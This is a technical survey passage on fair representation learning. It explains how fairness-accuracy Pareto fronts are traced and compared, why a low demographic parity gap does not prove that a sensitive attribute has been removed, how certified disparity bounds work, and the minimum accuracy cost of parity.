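The CAD-VAE preprint reports an accuracy of 77.3 per cent and an equalized odds gap of 0.268 on the attractiveness task. That gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates, while the 0.065 for FSCL+ is their average. The larger difference can be at most twice the average, so the comparable gap for FSCL+ is at most 0.13, less than half of CAD-VAE's. FSCL+ is also slightly more accurate, and both use a ResNet-18. Ma and colleagues did not include FSCL+ among their baselines, which are all autoencoders. The comparison isn't quite even, since CAD-VAE must also be able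 to rebuild the photograph and its classifier uses only 32 of its 512 coordinates. Still, the contrastive loss looks like the stronger supervised method on this task for a developer who knows the target in advance and doesn't need to generate images.

The FSCL+ loss contains no weight on fairness, and so no equivalent of λ. The published results give one pair of numbers for each task, whereas changing α and γ in FFVAE produces a range of trade-offs.

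## How is a Pareto front between fairness and accuracy traced?

Each pair of values for FFVAE's weights α and γ produces a different encoder, with its own accuracy and demographic parity gap. To trace a front, researchers train many encoders, measure them all in the same way, and discard any encoder if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

### Train, freeze, audit

Suppose the goal is a front for smile prediction, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The procedure that Creager and colleagues used for FFVAE would run as follows:

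1. Split the photographs into a training set for the encoders, an audit set for the classifiers that will use them, and a test set for the final measurements.
2. Choose a grid of settings, for example five values of α and five of γ, and train one encoder for each of the 25 pairs. The encoders see the photographs and the labels for sex but never the smile labels.
3. Freeze each encoder and delete the coordinate that holds sex.
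4. Train an audit classifier on the audit set to predict the smile from what remains of the representation.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy and ΔDP on the test set, and plot them as one point.
6. Keep the points that no other point beats.

The encoder is frozen because it could otherwise learn to encode sex again during the audit. Withholding the smile labels tests whether the representation is useful for tasks its designers did not anticipate. It also makes some comparisons awkward, since many methods need the target label to train. *SoFaiR* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2022) avoids this problem by replacing the classification loss of such methods with a reconstruction loss. Every method then trains without the target label, but the competing methods run in a form their designers never tuned.

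The axes also differ between papers. Where Creager and colleagues plot ΔDP, Gitiaux and Rangwala plot the accuracy of a second audit classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute. Gitiaux and Rangwala's fronts therefore show leakage against usefulness, and cannot be overlaid on a front drawn with ΔDP.

### Which points stay

Six invented models are enough to show the last step.

| Model | Accuracy | ΔDP | On the front? |
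|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.40 | yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.30 | no |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.12 | yes |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 | no |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.03 | yes |

Model 3 is excluded because model 2 is both more accurate and fairer. Model 5 is excluded because model 4 has the same gap and is six points more accurate. Among the remaining four models, the more accurate ones have larger gaps, so the choice depends on how much accuracy a user will give up for a smaller gap.

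Whether tied points stay on the front depends on the convention. Creager and colleagues keep a point unless another is better on both measures, so model 5 would stay, because no model beats it on both accuracy and gap. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, call such a point weakly Pareto optimal and leave it off the front.

A developer can also get trade-offs between those of two models by choosing between them at random. If she flips a fair coin for each photograph and uses model 4 on heads and model 6 on tails, the expected accuracy is the average of 0.76 and 0.66, which is 0.71. Each group's positive rate is also the average of its rates under the two models, so if both models favour the same group, the gap averages as well, to 0.075. If they favour opposite groups, the two gaps partly cancel and the result is even fairer. A biased coin moves the result along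 the straight line between the two points, so neighbouring points on a front can be joined with straight lines. The drawback is that the same photograph can get different answers on different days, which would be hard to defend to a loan applicant.

Choosing at random between two models can also beat a model on the front. A seventh model with accuracy 0.70 and a gap of 0.08 would belong on the front, because none of the other six beats it. But using model 4 for a random 56 per cent of photographs and model 6 for the rest gives the same gap and an accuracy of about 0.716.

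### FFVAE's fronts

Creager and colleagues first traced fronts on DSpritesUnfair, their set of computer-drawn shapes in which shape correlates with horizontal position. They trained the encoders with labels for shape and scale, and the audit classifier then predicted horizontal position. For an analysis of disentanglement on the same images, they used a grid of seven values of γ from 10 to 100 and eight of α from 0 to 1,000. The baselines were a β-VAE, a FactorVAE (FFVAE with α = 0), FFVAE with γ = 0, and a classifier trained directly on the images.

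When scale was the sensitive attribute, every method was accurate and nearly fair, as expected, since scale is unrelated to position in these images. When shape was the sensitive attribute, FFVAE removed almost all of the ΔDP with very little loss of accuracy, while none of the other methods reduced it by more than about 0.05. For groups defined by both shape and scale, FFVAE matched or outperformed the other methods at almost every level of ΔDP.

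That is a large difference, but some of it comes from the labels. The β-VAE and the FactorVAE trained without shape labels, so they had no coordinate assigned to shape. Creager and colleagues deleted whichever coordinate correlated most with shape, which left any information about shape in the other coordinates. The version with γ = 0 is the more informative comparison, because it did train on the labels and still performed worse.

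Results on real data were weaker. On Communities and Crime, a table of 1,994 neighbourhoods, FFVAE was generally more accurate than its rivals, but not for every combination of sensitive attributes. On CelebA, where the audit classifier predicted "heavy makeup", neither FFVAE nor the β-VAE dominated across the groups and subgroups described earlier. FFVAE was more accurate at every level of ΔDP for men without eyeglasses, but it found no solution with a low ΔDP for people labelled neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses. Creager and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by choosing sensitive labels ("male", "chubby" and "eyeglasses") that correlate weakly with one another and strongly with the other labels.

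### Points that a sweep misses

Wei and Niethammer point out that varying the weight λ of a fairness penalty can't find every point on a front. For the invented models, each λ selects the model with the highest accuracy minus λ times its gap. Model 7 (accuracy 0.70, gap 0.08) scores higher than model 4 (0.76, 0.12) only if λ is above 1.5, and higher than model 6 (0.66, 0.03) only if λ is below 0.8. No λ satisfies both conditions, so model 7 is never selected, however many values of λ are tried.

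Their alternative, called Chebyshev scalarization, minimizes the larger of two weighted losses instead of their sum:

max{ (1 − λ) R, λ U }

Here R is the prediction loss and U the unfairness, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If accuracy and ΔDP stand in for the two losses and λ is 0.85, model 7 scores 0.11, model 6 scores 0.15 and model 4 scores 0.21. The rule picks the lowest score, so it does find model 7. This matters less if decisions can be randomized, because choosing between models 4 and 6 at random beats model 7 on average. A developer who must give each person one stable answer can't do that, so missing points like model 7 is a real drawback.

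Evenly spaced values of the weight λ tend to produce models that cluster on the front, with long gaps between the clusters. Wei and Niethammer spaced theirs on a logarithmic scale and still found that many weights gave nearly identical networks. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) instead uses a reference vector, a pair of numbers with which the user sets the desired balance between the fairness loss and the classification loss. Training first moves the model into the region that the vector specifies, then lowers both losses while a constraint keeps the model there. Each point still takes one training run, but the resulting models should land where the user wants them.

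A sweep can also produce inefficient models. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regressions on US employment data, varying the weight of a fairness penalty from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.3, and compared them with the Pareto front between the loss for men and the loss for women. The penalized models fell well short of this front, so another model could have served one sex better without serving the other worse. The penalty was for individual fairness, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ΔDP, but it shows that a model can look efficient on one pair of measures and inefficient on another.

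### A whole curve from one model

Training 25 encoders to trace one front takes a lot of compute, and adding a point between two of them later requires more training. Gitiaux and Rangwala avoid both problems with SoFaiR, which stores the representation as a string of bits and lets the user hide some of them.

The method rests on the mutual-information identity from the previous section, rearranged as

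I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) + H(X | Z, A) − H(X | A)

The second term on the right is the uncertainty about the photograph that remains for a decoder that knows both Z and the person's sex, so it measures reconstruction error. The third depends only on the data. So for a given reconstruction error, the encoder that uses the least information also leaks the least about the person's sex. Intuitively, the decoder is already given the person's sex, so an encoder with a limited number of bits has no reason to use any of them on it.

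SoFaiR minimizes the reconstruction error plus β times the number of bits, and draws a new β between 0 and 1 throughout training. At β = 0 the loss doesn't penalize bits, so the encoder stores whatever reduces the reconstruction error. At β = 1 the loss equals the leakage plus a constant, so an ideal encoder would leak nothing. The range from 0 to 1 therefore covers the entire curve.

Each coordinate of the representation is a number between 0 and 1 with up to eight binary digits (bits), and the fairness setting β determines how many are kept. A coordinate of 0.7 becomes 0.699 with all eight bits. At β = 0.5 it might keep only five and become 0.6875. Loosening the fairness setting adds bits without changing the earlier ones, so the user can check what each step adds. On the Adult income records, tightening the setting first removed information about working hours, then about relationship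 status and occupation, and finally about marital status. Bits that correlated strongly with sex tended to be the last to appear.

Gitiaux and Rangwala score a curve by plotting leakage against reconstruction error and computing the area under it, where smaller is better. They first remove points that are worse than another point on both measures. If a curve stops before leakage reaches zero, they add a rectangle for the missing stretch, with a height equal to the lowest leakage the model reached. They then divide by the area of the whole plot so that scores from different datasets are comparable. The table compares SoFaiR with the same architecture retrained from scratch for each value of β.

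| Dataset | One model (SoFaiR) | One model per point |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Heritage Health, sex and age | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Computer-drawn shapes, orientation | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Tracing a curve of 16 points on the shapes took about 8 hours with the single model and about 137 with the separate models. On the two versions of Adult, the single model saved time without giving a worse result. But on the shapes, the only images in the test, the area under its curve was 50% larger, which is hard to call similar. The estimate of leakage, which comes from the average loss of five audit classifiers, is only a lower bound. SoFaiR also needs a label for A on every training example, because the decoder takes it as input.

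### Classifiers with a fairness dial

Other methods put the dial on a classifier. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, use loss-conditional training, a technique that Dosovitskiy and Djolonga introduced under the name You Only Train Once (YOTO). The network takes λ as an extra input, and special layers use its value to rescale the network's internal features. During training, the method draws λ at random and minimizes

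cross-entropy + λ × a smooth version of the fairness gap

for that value. The smooth version compares the two groups' average scores, because the share of positive predictions changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. After training, the user enters any λ and gets the classifier that belongs to it. One such network took about 105 minutes to train, against 40 networks at about 100 minutes each for an ordinary sweep.

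*You Only Debias Once* (YODO; Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains two complete sets of weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for a low ΔDP. For each batch, it draws an α between 0 and 1, builds a network with the weights (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂, and trains it with the fairness penalty multiplied by α. Another term keeps the two sets of weights from becoming alike. After training, the user can pick any network on the line between them. On CelebA and four tables of census data, the resulting fronts mostly coincided with those of 20 separately trained networks. YODO doubles the memory and adds 36 per cent to the training time on average. The paper's headline comparison, 3.53 seconds for YODO against 425 for 100 separate models, mixes up its figures. According to the paper's timing table, YODO took 4.25 seconds and the separate models would take 353, so YODO is still more than 80 times faster.

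Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start from the older idea of training an ordinary classifier and then giving each group its own threshold. Moving the thresholds traces a front with almost no extra computation, but the front is often poor. They show that it is better when more examples lie close to the threshold that parity requires. Suppose a photograph has a 30 per cent chance of showing a smile, and parity requires a threshold of 0.25 for that person's group. The classifier predicts "smiling" and is right 30 per cent of the time. If the user relaxes the fairness requirement and the threshold rises past 0.30, the prediction flips and is right 70 per cent of the time, a gain of 0.40. A photograph with a 45 per cent chance gains only 0.10, and only once the threshold passes 0.45. Their method, GFB, therefore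 trains the representation to move more examples close to the parity threshold. Its main drawback in this setting is that the classifier takes A as an input, so someone must know each person's sex at prediction time.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient reversal to a model that learns a new table from examples in its input, without further training. It traces the front across 120 tasks using several saved checkpoints from each of four pretraining runs with different fairness weights. Compared with the strongest ordinary model of this type, the final checkpoints improved the fairness measures by 32 to 75 per cent and lost 2 to 11 per cent of the accuracy. Unlike the classifiers with an adjustable fairness setting, this model also produces embeddings that others can reuse. On one census task, XGBoost classifiers trained on these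 embeddings were competitive with those trained on the raw data.

### Chance in the test data

A front is an estimate from a finite test set. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same trained model on two different test samples from COMPAS, a set of records about reoffending, and got visibly different curves. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, one curve looked clearly worse than the other.

They measure this uncertainty on a separate calibration set. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy lies within

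δ = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

of the accuracy measured on n examples (α here is the permitted error rate). For 2,000 photographs and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.030, so a measured accuracy of 0.76 could be anything from 0.73 to 0.79. Some of the gaps that separate published methods are smaller than that.

The next step is to turn the uncertainty about one model into a band around the best front that networks of a given type can reach. The upper edge is easy to find. If a model almost certainly has an accuracy of at least 0.73 and a gap of at most 0.17, then a gap of 0.17 is achievable at that accuracy, and a rival with a gap of 0.25 there could be fairer without losing accuracy. The lower edge is harder to find because we can't tell from one model's gap how much smaller an untried model's gap could be. Taufiq and colleagues train two extra networks in the ordinary way and, if either beats the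 loss-conditional model, lower the edge by the largest difference. This is a sensible estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the edge is low enough.

Across all datasets and fairness measures, 45 per cent of the points from an adversarial method lay above the band, meaning that their fairness gaps were larger than necessary. The share was 2 per cent for ordinary networks trained one λ at a time. It was zero for the loss-conditional model, but this is weak evidence because the band is built around that model. Estimates based only on the adversarial method's points would often overstate how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

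### Choices that favour one method

Selecting points on the test data makes a front look better than it is. Imagine 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 0.76, each tested on its own sample of 2,000 photographs. The highest test score will be about 0.784 on average, and a front built from the test scores keeps that model and drops the rest. Wei and Niethammer ran 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, 1,500 networks per method, and then kept the networks that no other beat on test scores. They describe the repeated splits as a way to average out chance, but selecting the best test scores from a pool increases its effect. Their summary score, the number of surviving points, also doesn't measure how good those points are. On income data with sex as the sensitive attribute, their method kept 44 points and an adversarial rival kept 13, but a front of 13 points could in principle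 be better than one of 44. The remedy for the selection problem is to choose the points on a validation set and report their test scores, even where those are worse. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that their best checkpoints would need this kind of selection, and give separate figures for the final ones.

Extra runs can improve a Pareto front but never worsen it, because bad models are left off. In Gitiaux and Rangwala's comparison, one adversarial method was run with 10 settings, the β-VAE with about 20, and a method with two weights with as many as 57 combinations. The method with 10 settings had the fewest chances of a good result by luck and the widest gaps between its points.

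Papers also differ in how they combine results from different random seeds. Suppose five runs of one method have gaps of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. Sakata and Fukuchi would report the mean, 0.12. *FairContrast* (2025), which applies contrastive learning to tabular data, pairs the average accuracy with the largest gap, so it would report 0.16. A front that pools all the runs could show 0.08. Each choice is defensible, but copying baseline figures from a paper that made a different choice can double or halve a method's apparent gap.

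Fronts that cover different ranges are hard to score. A common measure is the hypervolume, the area between the front and a reference point at the corner of the plot with low accuracy and a large gap. With the reference point at an accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5, the original six models have a hypervolume of 0.125. A single rival model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10 would have a hypervolume of 0.120, even though it beats models 2 and 4 outright. The hypervolume increases with the width of a front as well as its quality, and the choice of reference point changes how much each counts.

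Sakata and Fukuchi add an inverted hypervolume, measured from the corner where accuracy and fairness are best, which grows with every poor point a method produces. A low value helps a user who must choose a setting without testing it. The measure also favours narrow fronts, since the most accurate and the fairest models both lie far from that corner. On CelebA, GFB did best on both scores, with a hypervolume of 0.82 and an inverted hypervolume of 0.23. On UTKFace, FairBiNN, which trains a new model for each point, had the larger hypervolume (0.89 against 0.86) because its front reached lower fairness gaps, while GFB had the smaller inverted hypervolume.

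The loss-conditional model had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on all four datasets, and on CelebA it varied widely between runs (0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.15). This is difficult to reconcile with the results of Taufiq and colleagues, whose version performed about as well as 40 separate networks. Network size may explain part of the difference, since a loss-conditional network may need to be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to match it. Each group was also testing its own method against someone else's.

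Comparing a single point from each method is the least informative approach. If one method reports an accuracy of 0.82 with a gap of 0.40 and another reports 0.66 with 0.03, neither is better on both measures, and both points could come from the same front. Ma and colleagues report one result for each autoencoder method, tuned for equalized odds, so their comparison can't show how the ranking would change for a user who cared more about ΔDP. FairPFN, an earlier tabular model, has only one setting, but Kenfack and colleagues could still rank it because their own front included models that were both fairer and more accurate. When neither method is better on both measures, the only fair test is to sweep both methods' settings with the same number of runs and compare their gaps at equal accuracy.

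## Does a low disparity score show that the attribute has been removed?

No. Each point on a fairness-accuracy front gives the ΔDP of one classifier trained for one task. Another classifier might still recover a great deal about sex from the same representation, Z. A small gap for a smile classifier is therefore not evidence that sex can't be recovered from Z.

A low disparity score for one classifier does not show that the attribute has been removed, because the score covers only the information that classifier uses. Suppose an encoder gives 100 women and 100 men a representation with two coordinates. The first is 1 for 45 of the women and 45 of the men, so a smile classifier that uses only this coordinate has a ΔDP of zero. The second records long hair and is 1 for 80 women and 10 men. A customer who reuses the representation for another task may train a classifier that uses only the second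 coordinate, and its ΔDP would be 0.70. Anyone who guesses "woman" when the second coordinate is 1 and "man" otherwise will be right about 170 of the 200 people.

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) points out that a low disparity score can also come from a poor classifier. If the base rates of smiling differ by 0.20 between the groups and error rates are the same in both, a good smile classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a ΔDP of 0.16. A poor one with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 has a ΔDP of 0.04, even if both use the same Z.

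### Testing for leakage

To test whether sex has been removed from Z, a researcher freezes the encoder, trains an audit classifier to predict sex from Z, and compares its accuracy on new examples with guessing. If the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is a, its ΔDP is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 56 per cent, only six points better than guessing, therefore means that someone can build a classifier on Z with a ΔDP of 0.12.

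If an audit classifier can predict the sensitive attribute from a representation, that proves the attribute leaks, but a failed audit doesn't prove it has been removed, because a different classifier or training method might still recover it.

*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* reports that a network failed to predict the sensitive attribute from some adversarially trained representations. After standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a network no larger than the original adversary could predict it easily. For example, a coordinate might be 5.000 for every woman and 5.001 for every man. A network trained for a few thousand steps may never learn to use such a small difference, but scaling turns the two values into −1 and 1. People routinely scale data before training a classifier, so a customer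 could expose the attribute without meaning to.

Guessing can also be the wrong baseline. If shape correlates with position in a set of images, any representation that keeps position will reveal something about shape. For their computer-drawn images, Creager and colleagues therefore trained a reference classifier to predict shape from the images' five other true factors, without the image itself. When the weight α was large, shape was harder to predict from FFVAE's representation with the shape coordinate removed than from those five factors, so the encoder had also hidden some of the information in the other factors.

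### Encoders that beat their own adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran an early version of this test on tweets. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used an adversary with gradient reversal to try to remove the tweet writer's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. They then froze the encoder and trained an "attacker" with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets.

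In the sentiment task, the attacker could still predict race with 56.0 per cent accuracy, although the adversary's accuracy had ended at 49.0 per cent, about the level of chance. The attacker reached 59.7 per cent on 166,000 tweets that were not used to train the encoder. The other settings gave similar results.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training (%) | Attacker, adversary in training (%) | Attacker's ΔDP after adversarial training |
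|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 0.12 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 0.26 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 0.17 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 0.15 |

The adversary removed only about two percentage points for gender and age. The race results may exaggerate the problem, because a model assigned the race labels using the author's location and wording. The labels therefore closely follow dialect, which is easy to detect in a tweet.

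One plausible reason for the difference is that the adversary has to learn from an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker learns from a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the simplest alternative, that the encoder had removed the attribute only from the tweets it was trained on. An attacker trained on most of those tweets also did well on the rest. They also tried stronger adversaries. Widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 to 8,000 units lowered the leakage of gender to 55.4 per cent but raised the leakage of race in the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once lowered that race leakage to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. When they made 80 per cent of one sentiment class come from one group, the attacker reached 60.6 per cent despite the adversary. This setup is closer to CelebA, where the target and the sensitive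 attribute correlate.

A different attacker can recover much more information about the sensitive attribute. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) tested three adversarial methods on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. These included LAFTR, from Madras and colleagues, and MaxEnt-ARL, which rewards the encoder when the adversary is uncertain.

| Method | Accuracy on income (%) | Adversary of the type used in training (%) | Different attacker (%) |
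|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9 | 50.0 | 85.2 |
| LAFTR | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.6 |

LAFTR's training adversary had one hidden layer of 8 neurons, while the later attacker had three layers of 200. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the representation was enough for an attacker to recover the sensitive attribute. MaxEnt-ARL had the best score against its own adversary and the worst against the later attacker, so ranking methods by the training adversary's accuracy can put them in the wrong order.

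Giving the adversary more weight did not stop the leakage in Gitiaux and Rangwala's experiments on Adult. They varied the weight from 0.1 to 4 for LAFTR and from 0 to 100 for MaxEnt-ARL. At every weight, audit classifiers with two layers of 256 neurons could still predict sex from both methods' representations. Gitiaux and Rangwala trained both methods with their own reconstruction loss instead of the income labels, so the original versions might leak somewhat less. But Balunović and colleagues trained with the income labels and still found heavy leakage.

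The largest of these tests is by Cerrato and colleagues, who ran eight methods on six tables of data. They retrained each method at eleven fairness weights from 0 to 1, on 15 random splits of each table. They then used automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of classifier and their settings, to try to predict the sensitive attribute from each representation, for about 110,000 fits in total. Prediction accuracy fell to chance at high fairness weights for the four methods that add noise to the representation or round it coarsely, but stayed well above chance at many or all weights for the other four. This is surprising because at a weight of 1 the loss ignores the task and trains the encoder only to hide the attribute. On COMPAS, gradient reversal led to fair decisions, but its representation still revealed the sensitive attribute.

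### Why information survives, and what noise does

Cerrato and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. They argue that if a network has no randomness and its activation function never gives two inputs the same output, every layer carries exactly as much information about A as the input did. Intuitively, each person keeps a distinct vector, so someone with enough data could learn which vectors belong to women.

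The theorem is too strong as stated. Its proof assumes that each whole layer is one-to-one, but a layer also multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which can map two people to the same vector. For example, an encoder whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same vector and hides sex perfectly. The practical point still holds. Training rarely makes two people's vectors exactly equal, so it usually moves the groups closer together without merging them. This fits the scaling result, where a tiny difference was enough. The theorem does not cover activation functions such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, but when Cerrato and colleagues tried ReLU with gradient reversal, it did not remove the information consistently either.

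Noise destroys information only if users can't get around it. With FFVAE, they can do so by reading the means instead of random draws. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, and the encoder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess of a person's sex from one draw is right 69 per cent of the time. A user who averages 16 draws for the same photograph is right 98 per cent of the time, and one who sees the mean is always right.

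An owner who relies on noise should therefore release one fixed draw per photograph and keep both the encoder and the means private. However, data released this way may be less useful for training. When Creager and colleagues encoded each photograph only once, their audit classifiers overfitted, so they took a fresh draw for every training batch. Giving a user fresh draws would let them average the noise away.

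### Certificates for every downstream classifier

No set of audit classifiers can rule out another classifier with higher disparity, so some methods try to prove an upper bound on disparity. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) defines a demographic parity certificate as such a bound for any classifier that uses samples of the representation. Computing one requires knowing how well the best possible adversary can predict the sensitive attribute. If the attribute is sex, this adversary guesses "woman" whenever a representation z is more likely among women than among men. For an ordinary network, the likelihood of z is intractable because many inputs can lead to the same z.

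Fair normalizing flows (FNF), the method of Balunović and colleagues, use encoders for which it can be computed. A normalizing flow is a network that can be run backwards exactly. FNF first estimates the distribution of the input records for each group, then trains one flow f₀ for men and another f₁ for women. For any z, the density in group a is

log p(z | a) = log pₐ(fₐ⁻¹(z)) + log | det ∂fₐ⁻¹(z)/∂z |

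The first term is the likelihood of the record that would have produced z, and the second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around that record. Running the optimal adversary on samples from each group then gives the statistical distance between the groups' representations. This distance limits the ΔDP of any classifier and the accuracy of any adversary.

A reversible encoder can hide which group a point belongs to if the encoder is given that group as an input. Balunović and colleagues give an example with two groups of points in the plane. One group clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the target is 1 when both coordinates have the same sign. Flipping the signs of the second group's points moves its clusters exactly onto the first group's. The group is then impossible to recover, while the sign of the first coordinate still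 gives the target. Adversarial training, run with 100 random seeds, rarely found a representation this fair. The theorem of Cerrato and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the encoder receives only X. An encoder of this kind can be used only when each person's sex is known.

On Adult, FNF's upper bound on any adversary's accuracy in predicting the sensitive attribute was 61.1 per cent, which still permits a ΔDP of up to 0.22. The attacker that Balunović and colleagues trained reached 59.6 per cent. Accuracy on income was 84.4 per cent, about one and a half points below the adversarial methods. On other datasets, the loss of accuracy depended on how closely the target and the sensitive attribute correlated. On Heritage Health, a set of patient records, one classifier's ΔDP fell from 0.39 to 0.08 while its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On Communities and Crime, reducing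 the statistical distance from 1.00 to 0.53 lowered accuracy by two points, but reducing it to 0.23 lowered accuracy by sixteen.

The guarantee also holds only for the estimated input distributions. If each estimate is off by up to ε/2 in total variation, the true distance can exceed the computed one by ε, and ε is usually unknown. In these experiments, attackers trained on the real records stayed below the bound. Photographs would be a harder case because their distribution is much harder to estimate than that of a table with a few columns.

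### Certificates from counting

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid estimating distributions by allowing the encoder only a limited number of outputs. (A contrastive method with the same name is unrelated.) A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. Each split in the tree minimizes

(1 − γ) Gini_Y + γ (0.5 − Gini_A)

where Gini is 2p(1 − p) for a cell in which a share p has the label in question. The first term favours cells whose members share a target label. The second favours cells with equal numbers of women and men: it is zero for an even split and 0.32γ for a cell that is 90 per cent women.

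With so few outputs, a developer can find the best adversary by counting the women and men in each cell. In the earlier toy representation with three values, the shares were 60, 30 and 10 per cent for women and 50, 30 and 20 for men, so the largest possible gap was 0.10. A developer who doesn't know those shares could estimate them from 1,000 women and 1,000 men whom the tree has not seen. To be 95 per cent sure of the shares in all three cells at once, she has to allow for sampling error in each, which raises the upper limit on the gap to about 0.19. With 100 times as many people, the limit would be about 0.11. The full procedure also allows for error in the cells' sizes and in the overall numbers of women and men. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution or the type of classifier, but it needs the sample to represent the people on whom the encoder will be used.

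The certificates are valid but often loose. On Heritage Health, with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3 per cent accuracy and a measured ΔDP of 0.262, against a certified limit of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers of different types on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had a larger ΔDP than the original classifier, but all stayed below the limit. When they reused representations for new medical predictions, the certificates were sometimes of little help. For one condition, a representation with a measured ΔDP of at most 0.20 had a limit of 0.73.

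FARE's best accuracy was within 1.5 points of an ordinary classifier's on the original tasks, but the loss could be larger on new ones. For another condition, with gaps of up to 0.20 allowed, FARE reached 74.4 per cent accuracy and a rival method without a certificate reached 78.3. The rival could not get the gap below 0.05, but FARE could. A tree that splits on columns suits tables but not pixels. The counting procedure works for any encoder with finitely many outputs, so a developer could apply it to clusters of image vectors, but Jovanović and colleagues warn that clustering without regard to fairness is likely to give poor results.

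### Choosing the limit in advance

A FARE user learns the limit only after training. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user set it beforehand, along with a permitted failure rate. Their method, FRG, trains an encoder on 90 per cent of the training data, then trains a separate adversary on the encoder's output. It uses the remaining 10 per cent to compute a confidence interval for the adversary's ΔDP. With a limit of 0.08, an interval from 0.03 to 0.07 passes, but if the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.09, FRG returns "No Solution Found" instead of an encoder. It does not try again on the same data, because an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, ten independent tests of unfair encoders would let at least one through up to 65 per cent of the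 time.

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on three tabular datasets, training each method on 20 random samples of the data. With a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, FRG stayed within the disparity limit in at least 90 per cent of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90 per cent. LAFTR and several others met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, more often when the task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself. FARE also stayed within the limit, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted. Of the methods that reliably kept to the limit, FRG tended to predict best.

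Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10 per cent, since even with no failures they would rule out only rates above about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. More importantly, FRG's proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained network. FRG trains it against a frozen encoder, as Elazar and Goldberg trained their attacker, so it should be stronger than one trained alongside the encoder. But the confidence interval covers only sampling error. If a different architecture or a rescaled Z would allow better prediction of sex, the true gap can exceed the limit however much data the test uses. FARE's certificate doesn't have this weakness, which is part of why its limits are so much wider.

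## How much accuracy must fairness cost, and how close do trained models come to that limit?

When two equally large groups have different base rates, exact demographic parity forces an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap, so a gap of 0.20 caps accuracy at 90 per cent. This limit holds for any encoder, training method and amount of data. Trained models usually make more errors than this minimum, but often for reasons unrelated to fairness, since a photograph or a bank record rarely contains enough information to determine the label. Judging a fair model therefore requires an estimate of the best accuracy achievable on its data at each level of fairness.

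### What parity costs when base rates differ

Suppose 70 of 100 women smile and a classifier predicts "smiling" for 50 of the 100. At least 20 of its predictions must be wrong, because only wrong predictions can make the number of predicted smiles differ from the number of real ones. In general, a group's positive prediction rate differs from its base rate by at most the group's error rate.

To get from the women's base rate to the men's, one can go first to the women's prediction rate, then to the men's prediction rate, and finally to the men's base rate. These steps are at most the women's error rate, ΔDP and the men's error rate. The base-rate gap can't exceed their sum, so

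Err₁ + Err₀ ≥ base-rate gap − ΔDP

where Err₁ is the error rate for women and Err₀ the error rate for men. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound. They also proved a version for representations, in which the statistical distance between the two groups' representations replaces ΔDP. An owner who releases a well-hidden Z therefore imposes the cost on every customer, including those who don't care about parity.

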